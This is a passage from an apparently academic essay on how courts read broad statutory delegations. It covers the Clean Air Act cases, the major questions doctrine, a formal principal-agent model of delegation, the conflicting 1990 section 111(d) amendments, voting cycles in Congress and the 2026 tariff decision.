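Section 202 requires the EPA to set standards for any "air pollutant" from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. The Act's definition of "air pollutant" covers any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. Justice John Paul Stevens conceded that the legislators who wrote section 202 might not have appreciated that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. But he wrote that they did understand that without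 "regulatory flexibility" new circumstances and scientific developments would soon make the Act obsolete. He read the broad language as "an intentional effort" to prevent this.

On this view, a legislature can plan for cases it has not imagined, just as a careful parent can leave the choice to the babysitter without having thought about rain at three o'clock on Saturday. So Congress could have made "air pollutant" broad on purpose even though nobody in 1970 pictured carbon limits for cars. Stevens inferred that purpose mainly from the words themselves, but the Act's definition of "welfare" gave him some further support because it mentions effects on weather and climate.

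*Massachusetts* and *West Virginia* are compatible because the first, in 2007, concerned which substances the EPA may regulate, and the second, in 2022, concerned what means it may use. Legislators knew that scientists would go on discovering harmful substances. Even if they were unsure about the chemistry, they may still have had firm views about who should decide the future of coal. Neither opinion contains much direct evidence of what the Congress of 1970 thought about that.

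The Court had already limited the 2007 decision once. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), it refused to let the EPA read "air pollutant" in a permit provision to cover greenhouse gases, because millions of small sources such as hotels and office buildings would then have needed permits. In his 2026 concurrence in the Court's tariff case, Gorsuch described this as a ruling that the term "does not include greenhouse gases". That summary is too broad, because the 2014 decision concerned particular provisions and left *Massachusetts* in place.

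In February 2026, the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare, and repealed the vehicle standards based on it. The agency again argued that section 202 gives it no power to regulate for the sake of the global climate, and it could now rely on the major questions doctrine. Health and environmental groups challenged the decision in court the same month. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Massachusetts*, so the challengers can argue that it settled the point. For power plants, *West Virginia* rules out caps like those in the Clean Power Plan but not limits based on equipment at the plant. In 2025, however, the EPA also proposed to repeal its carbon limits for power plants.

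### Kagan and Gorsuch on deliberate breadth

In her *West Virginia* dissent, Kagan gave two reasons why a legislature would deliberately write a broad statute. Members of Congress "often don't know enough—and know they don't know enough—to regulate sensibly". They also cannot easily anticipate how circumstances will change. So they state a goal and let people with more expertise choose the means and adjust them as the facts change.

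If that is why Congress used broad words, a narrow reading defeats the instruction. A court that confines the words to what legislators had in mind restricts the agency to the same limited knowledge that led them to delegate. A demand for clear authorization has a similar effect, because it requires Congress to name important powers in advance, when Congress delegated because it could not tell which powers would turn out to be important.

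Gorsuch accepted much of this in 2026. He wrote that common-law courts knew people cannot foresee every case when drafting a document, and that some principals choose broad wording for that reason. But the courts often read such grants strictly to keep agents from exploiting loose language, and he argued that the major questions doctrine protects Congress in the same way.

This concession makes it hard for Gorsuch to present strict reading as a way to discover what the principal meant. If a principal chose broad words to cover the unforeseen, a strict reading gives the agent less authority than the principal granted, and Gorsuch has to argue that the principal is better off that way. The old cases do not establish this for a principal who had thought carefully about uncertainty. The general phrases in *Attwood v. Munnings* may have been a lawyer's standard wording, which a client signs without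 deciding anything about the cases it might cover. The decision in *Hawtayne v. Bourne* depended on how mines were usually run.

Kagan's argument has the opposite weakness, because a legislator who never considered a question may use the same broad word as one who deliberately left it open. Gorsuch raised a version of this objection, noting that Kagan and her colleagues had emphasized the breadth of the statutory language in four earlier cases but read equally broad language in the tariff statute narrowly. Kagan replied that she had used the same method each time, reading the words in their statutory setting with some common sense about how Congress normally delegates. Congress adopts many kinds of schemes, so the method will not always favour officials or always disfavour them. That is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it means that broad language alone does not prove that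 Congress trusted officials to decide the question.

Other parts of a statute can help show whether its breadth was deliberate. Section 111 refers to the system that the EPA's Administrator "determines" has been adequately demonstrated, so Congress gave the judgment to a named official, and it listed what that official must consider. It also required the EPA to review its standards for new sources at least every eight years, which would make little sense if Congress expected technology to stay the same. Together with the removal of "technological", these features suggest that Congress knew the EPA would be choosing among methods that Congress could not list.

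They provide less support for using section 111(d) to reorganize electricity generation. Congress put that power in a subsection meant to fill gaps, and would probably have put it somewhere more prominent if it had wanted the EPA to plan the country's energy supply. The Congress of 1970 probably trusted the EPA to find better ways of cleaning up a plant and never considered whether the agency might replace one.

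The later carbon bills, which failed, are harder to assess. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent's belief must be reasonable at the time of acting, so what the principal has said since the original instruction counts. A babysitter who asks about the amusement park and hears "no" cannot rely on Friday's general permission. But when a bill fails, Congress has given no answer. Members may have opposed the bill's details or thought the EPA already had enough power. Roberts therefore had good reason to treat the subject as controversial, but less reason to treat the failed bills as a refusal.

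### A model of when to delegate

Political scientists have a simple model that combines Kagan's concern about what legislators don't know with Gorsuch's concern about what agents want. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran used a version of it in their 1999 book *Delegating Powers* to explain how much discretion Congress gives agencies.

Policy outcomes can be placed on a scale that measures how well the public is protected from pollution, with the legislature's preferred outcome at 0. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and 0, so large misses are much worse than small ones. The outcome is r + s, where r is the strictness of the rule and s is a shock that nobody can observe when the statute passes. The shock has an average of zero and a variance of σ², which measures how widely it varies around zero.

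If the legislature fixes the rule in advance, its best choice is r = 0. The outcome is then s, and the expected loss is the average of s², which is σ².

Suppose instead that the legislature delegates to an agency that observes the shock before choosing r. The agency prefers the outcome b, so it sets r = b − s. This cancels the shock, so the outcome is always b and the legislature's loss is b². The legislature should therefore delegate when b² is smaller than σ².

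With σ² = 4 and b = 1, a fixed rule has an expected loss of 4 and delegation has a loss of 1. The legislature should delegate even though it knows the agency will never do exactly what it wants. Delegation remains the better choice until b reaches 2, where the two losses are equal.

In these terms, Kagan argues that σ² is large and Gorsuch argues that b is large. Both can be right, and the choice then depends on which is larger. But a legislature that understands its situation takes b into account when it decides to delegate. A court that reads the grant narrowly because agencies have their own aims may be correcting for a drawback that Congress knew about and accepted.

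Limits in the statute can improve the bargain. Suppose the shock is either −2 or +2, with equal probability, which gives the same variance of 4. A shock of −2 means pollution is more harmful than expected. The legislature then wants a rule of 2, but an agency with b = 1 chooses 3. If the shock is +2, the legislature wants −2 and the agency chooses −1. The table shows the effect of capping the rule's strictness in the statute.

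| Cap on the rule | Outcome if pollution is worse than expected | Outcome if pollution is milder than expected | Legislature's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| No delegation | −2 | 2 | 4 |

A cap of 2 halves the expected loss, because it stops the agency from going too far when pollution is bad but still lets it respond. The same cap can make delegation worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. For an agency with b = 2.5, the legislature's expected loss without a cap is 6.25, which is worse than under a fixed rule, but a cap of 2 reduces it to about 3.1.

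A court that reads a broad statute strictly adds a cap after Congress has made its choice. A cap at 2 lowers Congress's expected loss, a cap at 1 leaves it unchanged, and a cap at 0 raises it from 1 to 2.5. To know which effect its cap will have, the court would need a good estimate of both the uncertainty and the agency's aims, and it can't get either from the words of the statute.

If Congress knows how strictly courts will read its future statutes, it can protect itself by writing them more explicitly. In the last example, it should be willing to put in up to 1.5 units of effort to avoid the court's cap. The Congress of 1970 had no warning that courts would read its statutes strictly. According to Gorsuch's own history, the Supreme Court put aside its old scepticism in the second half of the twentieth century and began to encourage claims of extraordinary delegated power. Legislators who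 wrote broad statutes then had good reason to expect generous readings.

A court's cap is easier to defend if the agency's aims have moved away from those of the Congress that delegated, for instance because a new President appoints its head. A grant that was sensible when b was 1 may be bad when b is 3. But this argument requires evidence that the aims have changed, and the size of a rule is poor evidence because, in the model, an agency with b = 1 also issues a very strict rule when the shock is bad enough.

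### What congressional drafters expected

For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), the law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members with drafting responsibilities, from both parties and both chambers, to find out what the people who write statutes intend. One of the 171 questions was which kinds of gap or ambiguity drafters expect agencies to fill.

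Almost all respondents (99%) chose the details of implementation, but only 28% chose major policy questions. The figures for questions of major economic or political significance were somewhat higher but still below 40%.

These results are the best direct evidence for Barrett's claim about how Congress speaks. Most drafters do not think they leave large decisions to agencies through unclear words, and they said so before the Supreme Court made the major questions doctrine prominent in 2021 and 2022. The results also count against Baumann's complaint that Barrett's claim is false, at least as a description of what most drafters believe they do.

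The survey supports Kagan in other ways. More than a quarter of respondents expected agencies to settle major policy questions, so a presumption that Congress never means this will sometimes be wrong. Most respondents also said a wish to delegate to an agency is one reason statutes are ambiguous. The question was about gaps and ambiguities, while Kagan's argument is about broad words that Congress chose deliberately. A drafter might regard "best system of emission reduction" as a complete instruction with no gap.

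The categories are also hard to apply to a real dispute. The EPA could describe the Clean Power Plan as a detail of implementing section 111, and West Virginia could describe the same plan as a major policy question. The survey shows that drafters treat implementation details and major policy questions differently, but not where they would draw the line between them.

The survey's respondents were staff members, not legislators, and they answered in 2011 and 2012, about four decades after Congress passed the Clean Air Act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited the survey in the Supreme Court's 2026 decision as evidence that lawmakers pay more attention to committee reports than to the text of bills. If so, the exact breadth of a phrase may be weaker evidence of what legislators wanted than either side assumes.

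Newer work has mostly studied other people. Christopher Walker put similar questions to agency officials who draft rules, and reported in 2015 that they were more likely than congressional staff to think Congress leaves major policy questions to agencies. We would expect this disagreement if agents tend to read their instructions generously, but it doesn't show which group is right. Tobia, Walters and Slocum studied how ordinary people understand broad instructions, which is relevant to Barrett's reasonable reader but not to what drafters meant.

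### Postell's test of congressional intent

Researchers can study what Congress does as well as survey the people who draft its laws. Postell (2024), in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, reviewed political scientists' research to see whether Congress keeps major decisions for itself.

One long-standing theory suggests the opposite. Members of Congress want above all to win re-election, and broad delegation helps them do so. They can vote for clean air and take the credit, while the agency imposes the costs and takes the blame. When constituents complain, members can step in for them and take credit again. Under this theory, major questions are the ones Congress is least likely to answer, because any answer would anger somebody. Delegation also makes it easier to build a majority, since members who disagree about a difficult issue can leave it to the agency.

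If this theory is right, legislators can deliberately write a broad grant without trusting the agency. Those who delegate to avoid blame have considered the question and chosen not to answer it. The model above does not describe them well, because it assumes that they care only about the outcome. They may deserve criticism for their motive, but they have still left the decision to the agency. A court that narrows the grant is not recovering their answer, because they never gave one.

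Postell thinks the theory is incomplete because Congress has many indirect ways to control what it delegates. Its committees hold hearings and decide agencies' budgets. Congress can shield an agency's leaders from the President and require the agency to consult the public, which gives the groups that supported a law a chance to defend it. Until 1983, when the Supreme Court held the practice unconstitutional, many statutes also let one chamber of Congress cancel an agency's decision.

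He therefore revises Barrett's story. In his version the parents give the same instruction, but the sitter must seek other parents' views before making any big decision and must report back at regular intervals. He concludes that Barrett is right on one point, that Congress does not simply give away the power to decide major questions.

It is less clear that the controls Postell describes support narrow readings. Parents who expect regular phone calls can give a vaguer instruction, because they will hear about a trip to the amusement park in time to stop it. In the model, oversight brings b closer to zero, which makes a broad grant more attractive. The controls may therefore explain why Congress was willing to write broad statutes and intend them to be read broadly. They would favour a narrow reading only if Congress used them to signal that certain decisions were off limits, or if they no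 longer worked.

Postell does think many of these controls have weakened. Most of the major regulatory statutes date from when Congress regularly reviewed agencies' programmes and budgets, and he writes that this Congress is "mostly gone". An agency may now have broad statutory authority without the supervision that once came with it. He also cites studies that found that some procedural controls had only limited effects even in earlier periods. In one, the agency that ran Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, responded more to doctors than to patients, although its procedures favoured patients. These findings give a court some reason to be careful with old grants of authority, but they do not change what the enacting Congress meant. Postell acknowledges that it is unclear whether the intent of that Congress or of today's should count.

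Postell's main criticism of the major questions doctrine is that courts apply it uniformly. Different coalitions passed the regulatory statutes under different conditions, and each struck its own balance between discretion and control, so a presumption that fits one statute may be wrong for another. This is close to Kagan's position in 2026, although Postell is more sympathetic to the doctrine's basic premise.

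### *Loper Bright* and grants of discretion

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of any ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves.

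Roberts added that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion. A statute might authorize an agency to define a term, or let it regulate as is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then fixes the boundaries of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. One of his examples is a Clean Air Act provision that requires the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

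Under *Chevron*, courts treated an ambiguity in a statute as an implied delegation to the agency. But an ambiguous word is different from a broad one. If a grocer tells a clerk to meet a supplier at "the bank", the clerk may not know whether that means the riverbank or the building, and the grocer has not left that choice to the clerk. If the grocer says to buy "whatever fruit looks best", the meaning is clear and the clerk must choose. After *Loper Bright*, an agency can no longer claim power just because a statute is unclear, but it can still claim the discretion that broad words clearly give it.

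Kagan's account of deliberate breadth fits this rule well. If Congress wrote "best system" because it wanted the EPA to choose, discretion is part of what the phrase means, and a judge following the best reading must allow it. The provision's reference to what the Administrator "determines" also resembles Roberts's examples. But *Loper Bright* leaves courts to set the boundaries of an agency's discretion, and *West Virginia* was a dispute about a boundary. The EPA could clearly choose among systems; the justices disagreed about whether moving generation to another plant was one of them.

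## The 1990 amendments and a statute with many authors

In 1990 Congress amended the same phrase of section 111(d) twice in a single Act, and the two amendments give the EPA different powers. Since *Loper Bright*, judges must find the best reading of a statute. Kagan and Gorsuch both assume that Congress made one choice, and both present their readings as faithful to it.

The House passed its clean air bill by 401 votes to 21, and the Senate passed its own by 89 to 11, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*. A committee of members from both chambers merged the bills and kept both versions of the phrase. Both chambers approved the merged text, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. *Public Law 101-549* (1990) opens with the usual formula, "Be it enacted by the Senate and House of Representatives", so both amendments have the same legal authors and the same force.

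### Two versions of section 111(d)

Before 1990, the EPA could use section 111(d) for any existing source of a pollutant, unless the pollutant was on its list of common pollutants or its list of hazardous ones. The section cited the hazardous list as "section 112(b)(1)(A)". The EPA had been slow to add substances to that list, so in 1990 Congress wrote its own list of nearly 200 and reorganized section 112, which made the cross-reference out of date. House and Senate drafters corrected it differently.

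Zevin (2014), in *Dueling Amendments*, sets out both corrections. Section 302(a) of the 1990 Act, which came from the Senate, replaces "112(b)(1)(A)" with "112(b)", where the new list appears. Section 108(g), which came from the House, replaces the same reference with "or emitted from a source category which is regulated under section 112".

The Senate wording bars the EPA from using section 111(d) for any pollutant on the hazardous list, which does not include carbon dioxide. The House wording seems to bar the EPA from using it for any pollutant from a type of source already regulated under section 112. In 2012 the EPA began to regulate power plants under section 112 for mercury and other toxic substances, so opponents of carbon limits could argue that section 111(d) no longer covered anything those plants emit.

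| Emissions the EPA wants to limit | Senate wording | House wording |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from power plants, after 2012 | Allowed | Barred |
| Carbon dioxide from cement plants, which section 112 rules cover | Allowed | Barred |
| Carbon dioxide from ammonia plants, which had no section 112 rules when Zevin wrote | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mercury from power plants, when no section 112 rules covered them | Barred | Allowed |

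In the last column, "a source category" means the particular category that the EPA wants to regulate, as the agency argued in 2005. Zevin also describes a broader exclusion, under which the EPA could not regulate any pollutant emitted by any regulated category. Ammonia plants would then escape carbon limits because cement plants, which are regulated, also emit carbon dioxide. The EPA rejected this reading because Congress had written "any" elsewhere in the section when that was what it meant.

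Neither the House nor the Senate wording always gives the EPA broader authority. In 2005, the EPA removed power plants from section 112 and tried to control their mercury through section 111(d). The Senate wording was an obstacle because mercury is on the hazardous list. When the agency wanted to limit carbon dioxide ten years later, the obstacle was the House wording. A judge who always preferred the narrower grant would have followed the Senate wording in the first dispute and the House wording in the second.

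### How the EPA and the courts handled the conflict

The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which compiles the United States Code for Congress, printed only the House wording. Its editors explained that the Senate's change "could not be executed", because the House's change, which came earlier in the Act, had already removed the words the Senate's was meant to replace. But this part of the Code is only evidence of the law. The Statutes at Large, the official record of Acts as Congress passed them, prevail if the two differ, and they contain both amendments.

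*Grasping at Straws*, a paper by the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, uses the order of the provisions to reach the opposite result. It cites a 1978 decision for the rule that when two provisions of one Act conflict, the last controls, which favours the Senate. The House wins if an editor carries out the changes in sequence and the Senate wins if a judge applies the rule about last provisions, but neither method depends on what anyone in Congress wanted.

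In 2005 the EPA tried to give some effect to both amendments. It read them as barring the use of section 111(d) only for hazardous pollutants from a category that section 112 already covered. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the mercury programme in 2008 for other reasons. In 2021 two coal companies asked the same court to hold that the House wording ruled out carbon limits for power plants. The court refused, concluding that both chambers had meant to update a cross-reference without changing the law much, so section 111(d) still covered the plants' carbon dioxide.

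That reading preserves the section's role of filling gaps. It also avoids an odd consequence of the companies' reading, under which a single limit on a plant's mercury would exempt all its other emissions from the section. Still, the companies' reading could serve a sensible purpose, since it would keep an old plant from being subject to two federal programmes at once.

The court's method of honouring both amendments needs more defence than it may seem to. Suppose one owner of a shop tells the clerk to buy nothing from the north orchard, and the other owner tells him to buy no bruised fruit. To obey both, he would avoid everything from that orchard and bruised fruit from anywhere. He would need a special reason to think they had banned only bruised fruit from the north orchard. The judges had such a reason, because both amendments replaced the same outdated reference, but they drew that reason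 from the history and purpose of the changes as much as from the wording.

The Supreme Court did not settle the matter when it reversed the D.C. Circuit in *West Virginia v. EPA*. It said that "the only interpretive question before us" was whether the Clean Power Plan's "best system" was legal. *The Major Answers Doctrine* (Heinzerling, 2023) quotes and criticizes that passage. In September 2026 the EPA repealed its 2024 carbon limits for existing power plants, but it relied largely on cost and feasibility, according to *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (National Law Review, 2026). The courts may therefore have little reason to choose between the two wordings soon.

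Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent in the EPA's place would ask what the principal wanted. The drafters in each chamber may have wanted their own wording, or may all have wanted a routine correction. The committee that merged the bills probably kept both versions by mistake, and Zevin calls the result a legislating error. Few members who voted for the merged bill can have had a view about a cross-reference. Postell raises the same difficulty about regulatory statutes in general. He thinks the committee chairs usually understood the provisions they wrote, but most members probably did not know what those provisions would do in practice, so a court that follows the chairs' understanding lets a few members speak for the rest.

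A clerk given contradictory notes would ask the owners which one they meant. Congress could have resolved the contradiction with a one-line amendment, but it still had not done so when the D.C. Circuit ruled three decades later. In a 2014 immigration case, Kagan and Roberts had disagreed about who should decide when a statute's commands clash. Kagan, writing for three justices, would have let the agency choose a reasonable way to reconcile them. Roberts replied that a direct conflict is not an ambiguity, and that resolving it is a legislative choice. *Loper Bright* has since ruled out Kagan's solution, and Roberts's objection seems to apply to judges as much as to agencies.

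### Shepsle's argument and the voting cycle

Careless editing might explain the 1990 conflict, but Congress may also lack a single intent more generally. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in a 1992 article that Congress is a "they" and not an "it", and that to speak of its intent as one thing is an oxymoron. His reason was that majority voting can fail to produce a consistent preference at all. This goes further than saying that members disagree, since a majority of people who disagree may still prefer one option to every other.

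Suppose a legislature is choosing between a broad grant of power to an agency (B), a narrow grant (N) and no law (O). It has three blocs of equal size:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | N | O |
| 2 | N | O | B |
| 3 | O | B | N |

If members vote on B against N, B wins two to one, with the support of blocs 1 and 3. N beats O with blocs 1 and 2, and O beats B with blocs 2 and 3. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though every member ranks the three options consistently.

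The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. In each row of the next table, the winner of the first vote faces the remaining option in the second vote.

| First vote | Second vote | Result | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| B beats N | O beats B | No law | An amendment to narrow a broad bill fails, and then the bill fails |
| O beats B | N beats O | Narrow grant | A broad bill fails, and members pass a narrow one |
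| N beats O | B beats N | Broad grant | Members pass a narrow law and later widen it |

Whatever the legislature decides, two of the three blocs would have preferred something else. A judge who finds the statute unclear and asks which reading the majority favoured gets no stable answer. Two blocs prefer the broad reading to the narrow one, but two also prefer no law to the broad reading.

The record of the votes may mislead the judge further. In the first row, members of bloc 1 may foresee that a broad bill will fail. If they vote for the narrowing amendment, it passes with the votes of blocs 1 and 2, and the narrow bill then beats O. A historian would find a recorded majority for N over B, although a majority preferred B.

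The cycle depends on bloc 3, whose members want no law but prefer a broad one to a narrow one, perhaps because a narrow law would cover only their state's power plants. If they disliked broad power more, they would rank the options O, N, B, and the cycle would disappear because N would beat both alternatives. In general, cycles do not arise when members see the options as points on one scale, from less power to more, and each prefers options closer to their own favourite. So Shepsle's argument shows only that a legislature may have no collective wish. A court sees votes but not rankings, so it usually can't tell whether there was a cycle.

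### What a compromise implies

Most statutes are also compromises. A bill has to get past committees, both chambers and the President, and a minority can block it at many of these stages. An odd limit in a statute may therefore be there because somebody would not let the bill pass without it.

Manning therefore concludes that courts must keep the exact terms of the bargain. If an Act covers power plants above 25 megawatts, and a judge extends it to a 20-megawatt plant because that plant pollutes too and Congress wanted clean air, she gives one side something it may have tried and failed to win. Under Manning's argument, she may not narrow the Act either. If the supporters of regulation obtained a broad phrase, narrowing it takes back part of what they won. He therefore objects to clear-statement rules as a tax on Congress, although judges who favour narrow readings share his respect for enacted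 text. His rule is hard to apply to section 111(d), because the bargain there has two sets of exact terms.

The philosopher Andrei Marmor draws a different lesson from legislative bargaining. He argues that the norms of ordinary conversation carry over poorly to legislation, because legislators often speak strategically. In conversation, listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and will mention whatever they need to know, which lets people convey more than they say. If a colleague reports that some of the guests have arrived, we infer that others have not, because she would otherwise have said that they all had. Legislators address one another, their voters, the agency and the courts at the same time, and may want each audience to draw a different conclusion.

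Barrett's babysitter argument depends on this kind of inference. The parent and the sitter both want the weekend to go well, so the parent has no reason to hide what she wants. A senator who wants the EPA to have power over the electricity grid may have a strong reason to keep quiet, because mentioning it would lose votes for the bill. A senator who opposes that power may also keep quiet, hoping a court will later read the phrase narrowly. Both vote for the bill, and no one can infer from their silence that they agreed about the grid.

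Marmor's point weakens the inference from "Congress did not mention it" to "Congress did not want it", but it has limits. Legislators have some reason to write statutes clearly, since people must obey them, and most congressional drafters in the survey said they do not expect agencies to settle major questions through gaps and ambiguities.

Legislators sometimes agree on vague wording because it lets both sides postpone a dispute. Postell gives two examples. In a 2019 dissent, Gorsuch described a sex-offender registration statute in which legislators could not agree on how to treat people convicted before it passed, and so found it "expedient to hand off the job to the executive". The political scientist George Lovell found that legislators who worked on the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, made strategic choices about how much room judges would have to shape labour policy. Some of the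 resulting wording was ambiguous and even deceptive.

A numerical example shows why no single rule of interpretation can preserve such a bargain. Suppose a bill needs the votes of both supporters and opponents of a new power. The supporters value a broad grant at 10 but a narrow one at −1, because a weak law would relieve the pressure for a strong one. The opponents value a narrow grant at 4 and a broad one at −2. Both groups value having no law at 0.

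The supporters will block a narrow bill and the opponents will block a broad one. Suppose a bill instead uses a vague phrase that both sides think a court is equally likely to read broadly or narrowly. The supporters expect (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 and the opponents expect (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Each side expects to do better than with no law, so the vague bill passes. More generally, if p is the chance of a broad reading, the supporters accept the bill when 10p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/11. The opponents accept it when 4(1 − p) − 2p > 0, which means p < 2/3.

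If the court later adopts a rule that vague grants are always narrow, the supporters end up with −1. If it adopts a rule that they are always broad, the opponents end up with −2. Either rule gives the whole stake to one side and leaves the other with a law it would not have voted for. A court may have good reasons to adopt such a rule, since it has to decide the case somehow, but it can't claim that it is only carrying out the agreement. Announcing the rule in advance doesn't help either, because in this example p would then be 0 or 1 and one side would always refuse. The two sides would have to find another compromise or do without a law.

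### Heinzerling's objection to the default

Heinzerling, a professor at Georgetown, makes a more specific argument that the major questions doctrine is not neutral. The EPA decided in 2015 that the "best system" could include generation shifting, and in 2019 that it could not. It expected the 2015 rule to cut power plants' carbon emissions by 32% by 2030 and the 2019 rule to cut them by less than 1%. The Supreme Court demanded clear authorization for the 2015 decision but, by Heinzerling's account, let the 2019 rule stand without asking whether Congress had clearly authorized it. She reasons that if big policy decisions belong to Congress, an agency should need clear words to decide a big question in either direction.

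Defenders of the Court can reply that an agency needs authority to use a power but not to refrain from using it. A clerk who buys no apples has not exceeded his instructions, but he may have disobeyed them. Section 111(d) provides that the EPA "shall" set up a process for regulating existing sources, so the agency could likewise disobey Congress by doing too little. A rule that only stops agencies from exceeding their authority does not protect against that.

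Her argument proves that a judge cannot justify the Court's default simply by pointing out that Congress was unclear, because Congress was equally unclear about both of the EPA's answers. It does not prove that the default is wrong. Any default puts the burden on somebody, and Gorsuch would say that Article I puts it on whoever claims the power.

### Ekins on the legislature's plan

The legal philosopher Richard Ekins argues in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) that people can intend something together even when their private wishes differ. Members of a football team may disagree about the best tactic and still carry out the one their captain calls, because they have accepted a way of choosing. Legislators likewise accept that a bill with enough votes will count as the act of the whole body. The bill sets out a plan that any member can examine, and the legislature intends to carry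 out that plan. Members who voted against the bill, or who voted for it to please a donor, do not change the plan's content.

This is a good answer to the voting cycle. The order of votes may determine which plan wins, but it does not change the plan's contents. If the narrow grant passes, the blocs that preferred the broad one are not entitled to get it from a judge.

Ekins's account also makes sense of the D.C. Circuit's approach in 2021. If legislators act on a reasoned plan, an interpreter who finds two clashing amendments should look for a plan that has a place for both, and repairing a cross-reference is such a plan. His account is less helpful with a vague compromise. If two sides chose a phrase because it left their disagreement open, their shared plan doesn't resolve it, and an interpreter who finds an answer in that plan has probably added it.

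### Objectified intent in Scalia and Barrett

Barrett looks for objectified intent, an idea that comes from Justice Antonin Scalia, who used it to avoid searching for a shared mental state. In a 2017 essay, before she joined the Supreme Court, Barrett wrote that textualists read statutes from the viewpoint of an outsider to Congress. In the Supreme Court's tariff decision, the three justices who applied the major questions doctrine repeated her phrase about what "a reasonable interpreter" would expect Congress to do.

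Under objectified intent, a statute's text has a meaning that citizens and officials can discover, even though five hundred members may have had five hundred purposes, or none. On this view, Congress can still give an instruction.

It gives less support to the comparison with an errand. Barrett needs her outsider to conclude that Congress would have mentioned a large power, and knowing English is not enough to reach that conclusion. The outsider must also know something about how Congress delegates. But someone who knows how Congress works also knows that members sometimes leave large matters vague on purpose, and will be slower to treat silence as refusal. The strength of Barrett's inference therefore depends on evidence about Congress's habits.

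The 1990 amendments create another problem for the method. A reasonable reader of section 111(d) has to imagine one author who meant both amendments, but it is hard to see why a careful author would have changed the same words twice. A more realistic reader will suspect a mistake, but is then reconstructing how two chambers merged their bills instead of asking what a single speaker meant.

### Boards and co-principals

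Private agents often take instructions from groups. Section 3.16 of the Restatement provides for co-principals. A corporation can also be a principal, and its board normally acts by majority vote at a proper meeting. If a board votes five to four to buy a warehouse, the manager who buys it follows the resolution and does not need to learn what each director hoped for.

So having many members does not by itself stop Congress from resembling a principal. A group needs a rule that turns its members' votes into one instruction, and the Constitution has such a rule. A bill becomes law if both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. The House and the Senate look rather like co-principals, since neither can instruct the EPA without the other.

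A board resolution can be as vague as a statute, however, and the law of boards does not settle what a vague one means. Vague resolutions work largely because boards meet again. A manager who is unsure whether "a suitable warehouse" includes one abroad can ask, and most of the directors who answer will have voted on the resolution. Directors also owe loyalty to the same company, so the manager can reason from a common aim. Members of Congress, by contrast, represent voters whose interests conflict, and a statute may be the only thing a majority of members agreed on.

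The coalition that passes a statute is also less durable than a private principal. In private law, an agent follows the principal's latest instructions. But Murray Horn and Shepsle, in a commentary that Postell cites, argued that the coalition behind a statute tries to protect its deal from later coalitions. The members who pass a law may want the agency to resist whoever controls Congress ten years later.

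### Agencies that help write their own instructions

In the errand stories, the principal writes the instruction and the agent receives it. Walker, who surveyed agency rule-drafters, also found that agencies often help draft the statutes they will administer. Some of this help is public, as when an administration sends Congress its own bill. Much of it is what officials call technical assistance. A congressional aide sends a draft to the agency in confidence, and the agency's lawyers point out errors, explain how the draft would interact with existing law, and suggest wording. They may do this even for a bill the administration opposes.

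According to EPA, President Bush proposed sweeping revisions to the Act in June 1989, and both chambers passed bills containing the major components of his proposals. The executive branch thus helped write the 1990 amendments, which an executive agency would carry out.

The agent's part in the drafting could justify a more generous reading. An agency that helped choose a phrase may know better than any judge what problem it was meant to solve, and section 2.02 gives weight to a meaning that the agent knows the principal intended. But the agent's part could also justify suspicion, since courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer and may have hoped to gain from the doubt. Gorsuch's worry about officials who exploit loose language becomes more serious if those officials may have supplied it.

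Which consideration is stronger depends on what the legislators knew. If a committee asked for broad wording and the agency's lawyers made it workable, the breadth is still the committee's choice. If the lawyers slipped in a useful ambiguity that nobody else noticed, no member of Congress chose it, and the agency has a weak claim to benefit from it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two cases apart because the assistance is confidential. Even a well-documented exchange between an agency lawyer and a committee aide proves only what those two people understood, and few of the members who voted on the bill will have seen it.

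## The tariff case and a grant that is hard to take back

Congress usually has to bargain to pass a statute, and bargain again to change it. If the statute gives power to the President, he has a say in the second bargain, because he can veto a bill that would take the power back. Justice Gorsuch made this point in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. He offered it as a reason to read such grants strictly, but it also marks a large difference between Congress and a grocer, whose clerk can't veto the grocer's decision to take authority back.

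### The statute and the tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the President economic powers only after he identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declares a national emergency. He may then use any of nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit", on eleven kinds of dealings in foreign property, including "importation". The government's whole case depended on combining "regulate" with "importation".

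In early 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He put tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China, and then at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often. In April 2025 he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and a day later to 125%, which brought the total on most of those goods to 145%. In practice he used the tariffs to press other countries on foreign policy, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

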